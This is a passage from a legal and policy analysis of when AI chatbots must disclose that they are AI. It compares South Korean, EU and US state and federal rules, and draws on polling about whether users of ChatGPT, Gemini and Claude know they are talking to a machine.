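The industry worried more about other parts of the rules than about the obviousness exception. CCIA (2025), the trade association that also lobbied on the EU rules, described the exception in comments on the draft decree without asking for any change to it. It wanted the duties to fall on the companies that put AI into consumer products, since a model's developer often cannot see how its customers present the model. It also asked that one clear marking satisfy several duties, that compliance with comparable foreign rules count in South Korea, and that the ministry delay enforcement by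 at least six months and preferably a year.

On responsibility, it seems to have got part of what it wanted. Shin & Kim writes that the duties apply to the business that finally delivers the AI service to users, which in the example is the carpet shop. But in another example, the same newsletter applies the transparency rules both to a company that develops software for making actors look younger and to one that sells film-makers a service based on it. The developer behind the shop's chatbot may therefore have duties of its own.

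Recognizing foreign rules would make little difference to a chatbot's advance notice. An on-screen notice that meets the EU's stricter standard should also be good enough in South Korea, as long as Korean users see it in a language they understand.

At a meeting in the National Assembly on 6 January, reported in ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 시행 보름 앞으로…업계 '준비 부족' 토로* (2026), Jung Ji-eun of the Korea Startup Forum said it was unclear how much use of AI triggered the labelling duty. Jung also proposed exempting companies with fewer than 50 employees. Kim Hyung-jun of the National Information Society Agency, a public body, replied that context mattered more than a fixed percentage. That is reasonable, but a small company still has to judge the context for itself. *1월 22일 시행 예정되는 ‘AI 기본법’, 기업들은 준비됐나* (2026), an article in the newspaper 동아일보, similarly argued that the exceptions for obvious and internal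 use made the standard less certain.

Many companies were still unsure in the autumn. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries about the Act by late September, 212 of them about the transparency duties. The figures do not show how many companies asked about the obviousness exception.

The ministry has promised a grace period until at least 22 January 2027. During that time it will not impose fines, and it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. A missing AI label in a chat window is unlikely to prompt an investigation, so companies may have to wait until at least 2027 for a decision on whether a name like Claude is enough for the exemption.

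## American state laws and the reasonable person

In the United States, ChatGPT's fame matters under some state laws but not others, depending on when each law requires an AI notice. In 2024 Colorado passed a law with a general duty to give notice, except where it would be obvious that the user was dealing with AI, but the state has since replaced that law. California and Maine require a notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Utah requires one only if the user asks. New York requires repeated notices from AI companions even if every user knows they are AI.

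The reasonable person is an imagined member of the public with ordinary sense and care, the American counterpart of the EU's average person. The table applies each law to ChatGPT in its own app and to a refund chatbot on a carpet shop's website. The chatbot runs on a language model, calls itself "Emma" and never mentions AI. The table gives the likely results for adults.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | ChatGPT | "Emma" |
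|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act | Replaced from 1 January 2027 | Any interaction, unless AI status is obvious | No notice | Notice |
| Colorado, 2026 chatbot act | Duties start 1 January 2027 | Any use of a covered chatbot | Repeated notices | Exempt |
| California, SB 243 | In force | A companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | No notice | Exempt |
| Maine, 2025 chatbot law | In force | A chatbot used in trade may mislead a reasonable consumer | No notice | Notice |
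| Utah, 2025 rules | In force | The user clearly asks | Only if asked | Only if asked |
| New York, companion law | In force | Any use of an AI companion | Unclear | Exempt |

### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to the European rule. As reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1704* (2026), the Act required a company offering an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" to ensure that each consumer learned it was AI. The duty did not apply where this "would be obvious to a reasonable person".

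ChatGPT would probably have qualified for the exception. The exception did not mention vulnerable users or require that almost no doubt remain, so OpenAI would have avoided its main difficulties under the EU guidelines. Emma would not have qualified, because a customer could mistake it for an employee. The duty also covered companies that sell or license such systems, so both the shop and its software supplier could have been required to give the notice.

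Legislators postponed the start of Colorado's AI Act from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the replacement's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The old text may still formally apply in December 2026, though companies have had little reason to expect enforcement.

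The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the general AI notice. Companies must instead give notice when automated technology materially influences a "consequential decision" about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or insurance. A carpet refund is not on the list. If Emma helped decide whether a customer could pay in installments, the shop might have to give notice that it used automated technology in that decision, but it would not have to reveal that Emma is a machine.

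A second Colorado law, which the governor signed on 29 May, does deal with chatbots. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), it covers AI systems that are open to the general public and "primarily" simulate human conversation. ChatGPT plainly fits that description. From 1 January 2027, operators of these systems must tell users that the service is AI.

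The attorney general's draft rules, published in August as Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the notice for adults at the start of their first conversation each day and whenever they ask. It would also have to appear every three hours in a long conversation, unless a permanent label is on the screen. That label would have to be in type at least as large as the largest other text on the interface. The draft has no exception for products that are obviously AI.

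Emma is probably exempt. The version of the bill that the House amended on 20 April, Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), exempted software designed mainly for shopping, returns or customer service. The draft rules also exempt bots that keep to a narrow topic, such as billing. A bot loses this narrow-topic exemption if it can produce sexually explicit material or discuss suicide, as a general-purpose model without tight limits might.

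Colorado's 2024 Act required a notice from Emma and probably not from ChatGPT, but from January the state will require one from ChatGPT and not from Emma. This change makes sense if legislators now worry more about long, emotional conversations than about people mistaking a chatbot for a human. But it doesn't help the shop's customers, who, unlike ChatGPT's users, can't tell that they are talking to an AI.

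### California and Maine

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies only to "companion chatbots". According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled to believe" that they are interacting with a human, the operator must give a notice indicating that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human".

The law firm ZwillGen considers California's requirement similar to those in Colorado, Maine and the EU, but they differ when users are unsure. Suppose a reasonable person would think, "This is probably a bot, but it could be someone typing." Colorado's 2024 Act would have required a notice because it is not obvious to that person that they are talking to an AI, but California's law would not because they do not believe they are talking to a human.

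California's reasonable person test is easy to apply to ChatGPT, since a reasonable person who has opened the app does not expect to talk to a human. The same is true of Claude in its own app, even though Claude is also a person's name.

SB 243 does not cover Emma because it excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. An older California law on bots might apply, but as passed in 2018 it required intent to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity. That would be hard to prove against a shop that merely gave its chat window a friendly name.

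Maine's law fits Emma's case much better than California's does. *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 2025) prohibits using a chatbot in trade and commerce "in a manner that may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that it is human, unless a clear notice corrects the impression. "May mislead" is easier to prove than California's "would be misled". The bill's sponsor, Kuhn, said in a statement from Maine House Democrats that consumers deserved "open and honest communications in their customer service interactions". A chat window with a woman's name and no mention of AI is close to the case Kuhn described.

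Maine's law probably doesn't require ChatGPT to tell users it is AI, because a reasonable consumer who has opened ChatGPT knows from the brand that it isn't a person. This holds even if selling subscriptions makes every ChatGPT conversation part of "trade and commerce". OpenAI would lose that argument if it renamed the app "Emma" and stopped mentioning AI, even though the model would be the same.

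Maine's law has been in force since September 2025. It does not specify when or how often the notice must appear, according to Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management*. A shop would be wise to put the notice above the text box, where customers see it before they write.

### Utah's duty to answer

In Utah, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it when the customer asks. Under the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025), the customer's question must be "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. "Are you a real person?" should be enough, but "Hello, is anyone there?" probably isn't.

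This test does not depend on the brand. OpenAI and the carpet shop must give the same answer when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI, though ChatGPT's users have less reason to ask. Customers who fully believe Emma is human also have less reason to ask, so the rule mainly helps people who already suspect they are talking to an AI.

Utah encourages businesses to disclose that they use AI before users ask. According to Mondaq, a business can avoid penalties for failing to answer the question if its AI has clearly disclosed its status at the start and throughout the conversation. A permanent label is therefore safer than relying on the model to recognise every version of the question. For sensitive services in regulated occupations, such as legal or health advice, the notice must be prominent even if nobody asks.

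### New York and the laws passed in 2026

New York's companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the beginning of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". The European Commission's sample wording, "You are interacting with an AI system", leaves the user to infer this, so "This is an AI, not a human" would be safer.

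New York's reminder requirement has no exception for users who already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores explained that "you know it's an AI, but you start to treat it" as human and become attached. On this view, the reminder is meant to interrupt that attachment, even if the user isn't mistaken about what the chatbot is. A famous brand name is therefore no defence for leaving the reminder out, since Bores already assumes that users know what they are talking to. However, one line every three hours may not interrupt the attachment much.

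Many states followed in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. By September, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists those of New York, California and Hawaii as in force and the other nine, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, as starting in 2027. Mondaq gives an earlier date for Connecticut's law, 1 October 2026.

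Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve laws require operators to disclose that users are communicating with an AI. They leave out the condition in California's law, which matters a great deal for ChatGPT. Sheppard Mullin's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) describes no such condition in Washington's law, which requires a notice at the start and every three hours. Washington also goes further than the other states by requiring operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adult or child.

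These laws would rarely help Emma's customers. All except Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses. Hawaii's appears to cover only bots that sustain a relationship with the user, and refund requests rarely involve one.

### When ChatGPT counts as a companion

Many of these laws depend on what a chatbot can do, so they can cover ChatGPT even though OpenAI doesn't sell it mainly as a friend. California's definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". ZwillGen concludes that the capability is enough. On this reading, ChatGPT is a companion chatbot because it can comfort a lonely user and remember the conversation the next day, even if that user normally uses it for something else.

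Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* describes companions more narrowly, as chatbots "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs, and warns that the line may be unclear for multipurpose products. ZwillGen's reading is closer to the definition's wording. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't help ChatGPT much either, because it covers only chatbots used "solely" for that.

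For adults in California, whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot makes little difference to the AI notice. SB 243 does not apply if it isn't one, and even if it is, the law does not require the notice in ChatGPT's own app, because a reasonable person using it there would not be misled into thinking it is human.

In New York, a covered assistant must give the notice even if its users already know it is AI, so the duty depends on how the assistant is classified. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that the state excludes systems used "primarily" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that this describes most of what people do with ChatGPT. "Primarily" allows a broader exclusion than California's "solely", but the argument weakens as ChatGPT gains features for personal conversation.

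Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska largely avoid the problem by covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Those laws would cover ChatGPT unless an exemption applies. Colorado's draft rules treat paid consumer subscriptions as open to the general public, but not a system that only a company's staff can use. A workplace version of ChatGPT could therefore be exempt while the ordinary app is not.

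*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. A definition that excludes a general-purpose assistant helps its maker much more than an exception for obvious cases, because it also removes the other duties, including those on suicide and self-harm.

### Rules for minors

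The argument from branding is weakest when the user is a minor. In California, an operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. It must also remind the minor every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. If ChatGPT counts as a companion, even a sixteen-year-old who has used it daily for years still gets the reminder.

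California's duty depends on what the operator knows, so OpenAI could in principle limit the reminders to accounts it knows belong to minors. Colorado makes this harder by requiring operators to estimate users' ages. Under the draft rules, operators cannot treat an inconclusive estimate as evidence that a user is an adult. OpenAI would then have to maintain one display for confirmed adults and another for everyone else, or show all users a permanent label, which is cheaper.

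New York has taken a similar approach to other features. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on 28 October restricting twelve categories of companion features for minors, including simulated emotions and flattery. According to Brinsa, the law can apply to general-purpose assistants, and every user gets the version for minors until the company establishes that they are an adult. The law regulates how a chatbot behaves, so a company can't satisfy it by telling users that the chatbot is an AI, and it makes no difference how well known the brand is.

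### Federal law

Congress has not passed a general law requiring chatbots to tell users they are AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it judges deception by the effect on a reasonable consumer. Emma could be deceptive under that standard if customers believed a human was answering and that belief affected their decisions, such as whether to accept a smaller refund. The FTC is unlikely to find ChatGPT deceptive when it appears under its own name.

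The GUARD Act, a federal bill introduced in October 2025, could change the answer for ChatGPT. As introduced, it would require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, with no exception for well-known brands. Under a law like this, the differences between state triggers would matter much less.

The federal government has also been trying to limit state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler mentions a Trump administration executive order that challenges them, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC is dissatisfied with Colorado's replacement act. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so companies still have to follow the notice rules until Congress or a court overrides them.

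### Courts and regulators

No court appears to have decided whether a name like ChatGPT or Claude makes it obvious to a reasonable person that the product is an AI. The exception in Colorado's law was the best place to test the question, but the attorney general declined to enforce the law. The laws in California, Maine and New York are less than 18 months old.

Legal action against chatbot companies has mostly concerned harms that don't depend on a user mistaking a chatbot for a person. Mondaq describes lawsuits in which parents and former users blame ChatGPT for failing to prevent suicidal thoughts, a letter from 42 attorneys general about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, and an FTC inquiry.

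Colorado's draft rules give the best indication of how a regulator might approach the question. They would require the attorney general to judge if voice products used by minors give spoken reminders often enough. One factor would be whether the operator had tested users' understanding that they were talking to an AI. Such tests would also be useful evidence in Maine, where the carpet shop would struggle to defend its chat if many customers said that a woman called Emma had answered them.

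## ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in their own apps

The makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all use the word "AI" in their app store descriptions, so an adult who installs one of these apps can usually read that it is an AI before typing the first question. The text inside the apps has been less helpful, because the warning about mistakes beside the text box has tended not to mention that an AI makes them. Polling suggests that few people think a human writes the answers, though most people are wrong about what the software does. People who never chose the app are probably the most likely to be mistaken about whether it is an AI.

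### From the app store to the text box

OpenAI's subtitle for ChatGPT in Apple's App Store is "Your everyday AI assistant". Google describes Gemini there as a "personal, proactive and powerful AI assistant", and Anthropic introduces Claude as "your AI problem solver and thinking partner". These descriptions probably don't count as AI notices under the EU rule, since people who use the website or borrow a phone never see them, but they are good evidence that people who installed the apps knew they were getting an AI.

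The apps' names are less helpful in identifying them as AI. Anthropic's *How do I install the Claude for iOS app?* tells users to search the store for "Claude by Anthropic", which doesn't say that the product is an AI. "Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being, so the full name, if anything, suggests a human.

| What the user sees | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | "GPT" hints at AI | No mention of AI | No mention of AI |
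| App Store description, 2026 | States AI status | States AI status | States AI status |
| Greeting or sign-in page, undated | Users can often skip sign-up | "Your personal assistant" | States AI status |
| Line near the text box | Warns of errors (2024) | Warns of errors (2024 and later) | Warns of errors (2024) |
| Voice feature, as the App Store page describes it | No mention of AI | No mention of AI | "AI voice assistant" |

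An older sign-in page for Claude, Anthropic's *Your ideas, amplified*, described it as "a next generation AI assistant". Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of examples for interface designers, shows a Google greeting that welcomed people to "Gemini, your personal assistant", which is too vague for the European Commission. The small print below mentioned "Google AI", but only to explain that Google reviews chats and uses them to improve it. A new user would have to infer that Google AI was also answering them.

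*AI Disclaimers*, a June 2024 post by the blogger mvark, collected the warnings shown by several chatbots. ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude's was almost the same, and Gemini's mentioned inaccurate information, "including about people". Google later shortened Gemini's to "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes as a permanent footnote in Gemini chats.

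None of these lines identifies the product as AI. "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses" could also describe a human clerk. Adding three words to make it "Claude is AI and can make mistakes" gives users an AI notice as well as a warning about errors. Companies can reword such a line overnight, so an authority investigating a missing notice would need to know what was on the screen on the day in question.

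The error warnings were meant to address mistakes rather than to tell users they are talking to an AI. Microsoft presents Gemini's warning as a way to reduce overreliance, and adds that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users. The trade association CCIA writes in its *Response to Call for Input*, a submission to British regulators, that many AI services already have visible disclosures, "particularly relating to the potential for inaccuracies". An alert reader might infer from the warning that they are talking to an AI, since companies seldom post one about their employees, but the EU requires an explicit statement.

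Users who look for more information can find it on OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, which explains that ChatGPT can produce misleading answers "like any language model". This identifies ChatGPT as a language model, but the term is technical, and most people visit a help page only after something has gone wrong.

In voice mode, someone who isn't looking at the screen won't see the written line. OpenAI suggests using its voice mode to "Settle a dinner table debate". The person who turns it on knows that an AI will answer, but the other guests hear a fluent voice coming out of a phone and might think a person is on speaker. The host will normally explain, but the company can't count on that. If a guest then joins the conversation, the European Commission would treat it as that guest's first interaction, so a short spoken introduction would be a better notice than anything on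 the screen.

### How many people recognise the names

People may know by reputation that a product is an AI, even if its name doesn't make that clear. The best international figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025), for which YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each of six countries in June and July 2025. The table gives the percentage who had heard of each product.

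| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 79 | 36 | 6 |
| France | 77 | 49 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 53 | 8 |
| United States | 73 | 59 | 13 |
| Japan | 70 | 46 | 6 |
| Argentina | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Even ChatGPT was unknown to between a fifth and a third of respondents. Awareness of Gemini varied widely by country, and Claude was almost unknown outside the United States. If the obviousness exception depended on reputation among the whole population, there would have been a decent argument in mid-2025 that it covered ChatGPT, but none that it covered Claude.

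These numbers go out of date quickly. Across the six countries, recognition of Gemini rose from 17% to 50% in a year. Claude seems to have followed in 2026. Pink's *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting*, written for the polling company Morning Consult, reports that awareness of Claude rose by 13 percentage points in four months early that year. The Morning Consult newsletter *Our Best Intel* puts the rise at 15 points among people aged 45 to 64. The gain alone is as large as Claude's entire American figure in the Reuters Institute's survey, although the two surveys may not be strictly comparable.

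The wording of the Reuters Institute's question is a bigger problem. YouGov asked, "Have you heard of any of the following generative AI chatbots or tools?" Someone who remembers "Gemini" from a billboard can truthfully tick the box, even if they only learned from the question that it is a chatbot. A pollster would have to show the name alone and ask what it is to find out what it conveys. Some people would answer that Gemini is a star sign, and a few might say that Claude is a person.

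Other surveys have similar limits. In March, Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered American voters which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of. The researchers call this "a simple awareness question" and asked no follow-up. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI?* (2026) used a five-point scale and counted only those who felt very or extremely familiar with a platform. ChatGPT came first and Gemini generally second, but the gaps varied considerably between demographic groups. Feeling very familiar with a product is closer to knowing what it is, but respondents still rated their own familiarity.

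Age differences are easier to see in usage figures. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the percentage of American adults who ever use each product. The survey took place in February 2026, and Pew's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) reports a sample of 5,119 and a margin of error of 1.6 points for all adults.

| Age | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
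|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61 | 30 | 10 |
| 30–49 | 55 | 34 | 9 |
| 50–64 | 37 | 20 | 4 |
| 65 and over | 19 | 11 | 1 |

Someone who uses ChatGPT has had more chances to learn what it is than someone who has only heard the name. But people who have never opened it may still know what it is from reading about it. The table does show that most older Americans would be first-time users if they opened one of these apps.

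The EU rule requires the notice by the first interaction, so the number of first-time users matters. CCIA cites research by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which the share of adults using AI chatbots grew from 31% to 54% in one year. If that is right, roughly two in five users at the end of that year had not been users at its start.

Reputation among the general public also matters less than these figures suggest, because the average person test concerns a product's likely users. Most of Claude's users have heard of it or read its store page, even if few people in Denmark know its name. So for Claude, the user's choice to use it is a better argument than its reputation. Both arguments apply to ChatGPT, but its larger audience also includes more people who came to it by accident.

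These figures don't cover children, because Pew Research Center surveyed only adults and the youngest age group in the Reuters Institute's usage figures is 18 to 24. The App Store rates ChatGPT for ages 13 and up, but on the same page OpenAI suggests using it to "Explain electricity to a dinosaur-loving kid", so OpenAI should foresee small children using the app.

### What people think produces the answers

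The most useful poll on this question comes from the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, which asked people in 2025 what actually happens when they put a question to a tool like ChatGPT. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports the answers:

- 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% chose the correct answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.
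- 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

In the poll, 72% were wrong about how ChatGPT works, but 94% knew that no person was writing the replies. The 94% includes people who chose the database or the script, since both are machines. Only this second figure bears on whether users need to be told that ChatGPT is an AI. A woman who thinks it is a large encyclopaedia with a search box may trust it far too much, but she knows she isn't talking to a person.

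Mishra worries mainly about the database answer, because people who think a chatbot looks things up may mistake its guesses for verified facts. An AI notice wouldn't correct this belief, and using the tools doesn't seem to either. Among regular users, 27% answered correctly and 44% thought the chatbot looked up answers in a database, almost the same as everyone else.

At least some of the 6% who chose the human probably meant it. Some people in any online poll click without reading, but for that to explain the whole 6%, about 24% of respondents would have had to pick at random among the four answers, which seems too many. Mishra notes that the mistake was fairly consistent across demographic groups, which suggests that it isn't confined to older people.

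Those respondents also chose the human after a question explicitly about AI. They may believe "AI" is the name of a service staffed by people. If so, "You are interacting with an AI system" might not correct them, while "This is a computer program. No person writes the replies" probably would.

The companies' own practices make it easier to mistakenly think a person is answering. Google's small print has told Gemini users that their chats "are reviewed", and BGR reports that Google may keep conversations for up to three years after a human reviewer has flagged them. A user who knows that people read some chats could reasonably suspect that people also write some of the answers.

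Unprompted answers are in some ways better evidence, because respondents have to mention a machine without being given the idea. In British polling for CCIA by the firm Freshwater, the most common description of AI was a system that simulates or mimics human intelligence. One person called it an "automated system that can think like a human but faster". CCIA argues for lighter regulation and chose which answers to quote. The poll was also about AI in general, so it doesn't show that the same people would recognise Claude as an example.

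People's everyday language can make them sound more confused about chatbots than they are. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that interviewees in the United States and India lacked clear words for what chatbots do, and fell back on human ones such as "thinking". App Store reviewers often use human terms too, and the following three knew they had downloaded an AI. One refers to Claude as "he". Another begins by describing a long-standing suspicion of AI, and was amazed that talking to Claude was like talking to "an actual person". A third opens with a complaint about AI slop, then recommends talking to Gemini "like you would a person".

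### People who did not choose the app

Suppose a man's daughter opens ChatGPT on her phone and hands it to him so he can ask about his tomato plants. He hasn't seen the app store page or created an account, so he can go only by the name, the screen and what his daughter tells him.

He could end up in the same position on a library computer, because people can often use ChatGPT without signing up. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* says a visitor can "enter your prompt in the text box to get started", including in Europe and the UK, although the site asks some users to log in. Without a sign-up page, OpenAI has one fewer place to tell people what they are about to use. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, people form a contract with the company by using the service, so the father may have accepted terms he has never seen, including any AI notice in them.

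In practice his daughter will probably say something, and what she says depends on the brand. "Ask ChatGPT" sounds like a product. "Ask Gemini" is odd, but few people would expect a human. "Here, ask Claude, he's good with tomatoes" could easily refer to a neighbour. A first name does little harm to a user who has installed the app and read its description, but it matters much more when someone hears the name second-hand.

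A child on a family tablet has the same difficulty, and the company has less chance of noticing. The account belongs to a parent, so a system that shows special notices to accounts registered to minors wouldn't show them to a seven-year-old using it. Age ratings and parental controls may stop the child from downloading an app, but they can't detect who is using the tablet after an adult has logged in. The child would see a permanent line such as "Claude is a computer, not a person" whichever account is open.

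The exception could still apply to everyone else. People who borrow a device are presumably a small part of the audience, and most of them get some explanation from the owner. But they learn nothing from the store page or the sign-up process, so a company can't rely on those to show that AI status is obvious to them.

### Long conversations and repeated reminders

People who know at the start that they are using an AI may become less sure after weeks of intimate conversation. They could come to suspect that a human has taken over, which an AI notice would directly contradict. They could also come to believe that the AI is conscious and cares about them. The notice wouldn't contradict that belief, because they already agree that they are talking to an AI.

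The psychological literature mostly concerns attachment, which requires neither belief. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, two researchers argued that laws making chatbots repeat that they are not human may be ineffective or even harmful (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*). According to MSUToday (2026), several studies have found that people who feel connected to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human and become strongly attached anyway. Reminding them of this gives them no reason to change.

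The paper's argument that reminders do harm is more speculative. One worry is that they encourage the dependency they are supposed to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* suggests this could happen because knowing that a system is artificial can increase people's trust and make them disclose more about themselves. This is plausible, since many people would rather confess something embarrassing to a machine than to a colleague. If so, a notice could succeed in telling users that they are talking to an AI and still lead them to rely on it more.

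The other worry is that reminders could distress users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes users who get emotional support from a chatbot and are sad because they know it isn't human. One of the researchers, Campos-Castillo, warns that reminders could in extreme cases contribute to suicidal thoughts, and mentions a young person who died by suicide after sending a final message about joining a chatbot in its reality. The message suggests that the young person didn't think the chatbot was an ordinary human, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused the death or would have made it more likely.

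There is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment, and there is a reason to expect that they wouldn't. The case that they cause harm is weaker, because it is still a hypothesis. The companies could test it by showing reminders to a random half of their heavy users and comparing how long people in each group stay, how they feel and how many other people they talk to.

In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, the research institute Data & Society recommends that states replace one-time notices with regular reminders. It wants these reminders to have different content, covering the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence, so the recommendation does not flatly contradict the opinion paper. A user who has known for months that ChatGPT is an AI may still learn from a reminder that cancelling plans with friends to talk to it is a warning sign.

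There is still disagreement about when to remind users. Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that people who only want a recipe wouldn't see them. But the opinion paper's argument about distress applies most to those emotional or intimate conversations. Little evidence supports reminding lonely people every few hours that they are talking to an AI, and doing so might be cruel. Until somebody tests this, it seems sensible for chatbots to say clearly that they are AI at the start and whenever a user asks, and to use later interruptions for advice about dependence.

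This research slightly strengthens the companies' case for relying on the obviousness exception. If even strongly attached users know they are talking to an AI, long conversations don't make AI status much less obvious. The research also suggests that an AI notice would do little to protect those users.

### If 98% of a billion users know

Suppose a billion people use an assistant in its own app, and 98% of them know that it is an AI. The other 2%, or 20 million people, think a person is answering or aren't sure.

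In the survey, 98% of users tick "AI", so the provider can argue that the typical user knows it is AI and that no notice is due under an average person test. But the European Commission also wants that user to have almost no doubt. The survey doesn't measure doubt very well, because someone who is only fairly sure ticks the same box as someone who is certain.

Under a test of the whole audience, the provider must give the notice if anyone still needs to be told that they are using AI. There are 20 million such people. Even if 99.9% of a billion users knew, a million would still need to be told, so no product of that size could realistically pass.

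The percentage of users who are mistaken, however, is a better guide than the number to how obvious an assistant's AI status is. If a small app has 10,000 users and only 60% know that it is an AI, 4,000 are mistaken. The famous assistant has 5,000 times as many mistaken users, but a user of the small app is twenty times more likely to be mistaken. The number is still useful for showing how many people a notice could help.

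It also matters who the 20 million are, because the overall figure is 98% whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in one group. Suppose 50 million of the users are over 75. If the mistakes are spread evenly, one million of them are mistaken, which is 2%, the same as in any other group. If half of all the mistaken users are over 75, then 10 million of the 50 million are mistaken, or one in five, compared with about 1% of everyone else.

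On the looser reading of the European Commission's guidelines, the exception could apply in the first case but not the second, where it is clearly less obvious to a vulnerable group that they are using AI. On the strict reading, it applies in neither case, because the public has access. A provider that wants to rely on the exception therefore needs figures by age, and probably by disability and experience with AI, not just a high overall figure.

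The real share might be lower than 98%. If the Searchlight Institute's 6% applied to these users, 60 million of them would think a human was writing. However, that poll covered Americans in general, and some respondents may have been guessing.

If 98% of users already know they are talking to an AI, the notice would be unnecessary for 49 people for every one it could inform. If only half of the mistaken users read it, the ratio would be 98 to one. That adds up to a lot of wasted reading, but each person who already knows would spend only about a second on it, once.

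## Siri and Alexa

An Austrian regulator gives Siri and Alexa as examples of products that need no AI notice, while the German Bar Association considers "Hello, I am Siri" an inadequate notice. Both can be right, because a product may be so well known that it needs no notice, even though stating its name doesn't count as one. But the Austrian example has become harder to defend since the European Commission published its July guidelines and Apple and Amazon started using language models in Siri and Alexa.

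### A famous name and a proper notice

RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, runs a service desk that advises people on AI. The desk's web page *Information, disclosure and labelling obligations* illustrates the obviousness exception with voice assistants "such as Siri (Apple) or Alexa (Amazon)".

RTR doesn't explain why AI status is obvious in these cases. If it is because the products are well known, a little-known company selling the same kind of speaker would still have to tell users they are dealing with AI. If it is because users give voice commands, that company would be exempt too, since few people who say a wake word to a speaker expect a person to answer. RTR mentions ChatGPT on the same page, but only as a system whose output needs machine-readable marking.

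The German Bar Association's *Stakeholder consultation on transparency requirements for certain AI systems* (2025) seems to take the opposite view. In October 2025 the association answered a European Commission questionnaire asking for examples of AI notices and whether each was appropriate. It approved "You are interacting with an AI system" but rejected "Hello, I am Siri. How can I help you". It explained that many users know Siri and Alexa are AI chatbots, but that the notice is not clear.

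RTR was considering whether Apple has to give a notice at all, and the association was considering whether this greeting would be good enough if it did. The greeting gives only a name, so people who don't already know what Siri is wouldn't learn from it that Siri is an AI. If Apple relied on RTR's example and a court later decided that the exception didn't apply, Apple couldn't use the greeting as a defense.

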